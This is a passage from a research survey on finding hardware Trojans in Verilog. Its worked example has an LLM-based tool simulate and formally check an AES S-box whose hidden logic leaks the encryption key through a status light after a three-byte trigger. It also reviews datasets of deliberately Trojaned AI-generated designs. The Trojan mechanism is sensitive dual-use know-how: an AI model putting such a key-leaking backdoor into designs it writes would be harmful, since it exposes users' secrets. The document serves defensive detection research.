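The example is an AES S-box, the part of an encryption circuit that replaces each byte with another according to a fixed table. When three particular bytes arrive in a row, a Trojan in the S-box sends the secret key out through a status light, one bit per clock cycle for eight cycles. Three random bytes have about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching the sequence.

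After a user uploads the file and asks for a security analysis, VeriChat works through four stages:

1. **Syntax.** The simulator's compiler reports no errors or warnings, which says nothing about whether the design is safe.
2. **Synthesis.** The circuit has seven storage bits that a plain S-box would not need. Two record progress through the trigger sequence, one stores whether the Trojan is active, three count the leaked bits and one drives the status light. The status light is also separate from the logic that does the S-box's work.
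3. **Simulation.** The language model writes a test with random bytes, then an incomplete version of the trigger sequence, and finally the full sequence with a known key. The key appears on the status light after the full sequence, while the normal output remains correct.
4. **Formal verification.** The model writes an assertion that the status light must stay off during the eight cycles after the sequence. The solver finds a counterexample.

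The first two attempts at the fourth stage produced assertions that were too broad, such as rules about the Trojan's own internal signals. VeriChat returned the error logs to the model, and the third attempt tested only the key leak.

The solver reported a failure at its first step, before three bytes could have arrived, so its counterexample probably starts with the registers already in a state that breaks the rule and does not reproduce the full attack. The simulation is more convincing evidence because it started from normal operation and then activated the Trojan through its inputs.

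VeriChat outputs a set of suspicious signals, and an engineer can easily find the lines that write them. This needed no slicing, but slicing would show the separation between the status light and the S-box logic. A slice from the light would include the trigger and the leak, which a slice from the encrypted byte would leave out.

The example was also unusually favourable. An S-box has a standard function, so the assistant could largely predict which registers it should contain. The file was small, and one of the extra signals was named `trojan_armed`. Saha and colleagues present only one Trojan case and no comparable test on a clean design, so there is no success or false-alarm rate to compare with those of the other methods.

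Even so, unlike TrojanLoC and TrojanWhisper, simulation provided a run in which the payload acts. Like the solver in concolic testing, the model could derive the three bytes from the code rather than guess them.

### No direct test on AI-written Verilog

No published study appears to have used program slicing or delta debugging to find deliberately hidden logic in AI-written Verilog. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, a 2026 survey, covers work from identifying what needs protection to choosing countermeasures, but mentions neither technique.

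The closest studies each cover part of the problem. Miftah and colleagues used slicing to locate security flaws, but they worked on an existing open-source chip and had tests that exposed the flaws. BluesFL combined slicing with a language model, but it searched for accidental bugs in the Ibex processor. TrojanLoC located Trojans in a set of thousands written by AI, but it didn't use dependences or test results to do so.

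The TrojanInS dataset has some of what such a study would need. It pairs every infected design with its clean original and labels the planted lines, so researchers could check whether a search had found the right ones. Delta debugging would also need tests that activate the triggers, and Xiao and colleagues list none among the dataset's contents.
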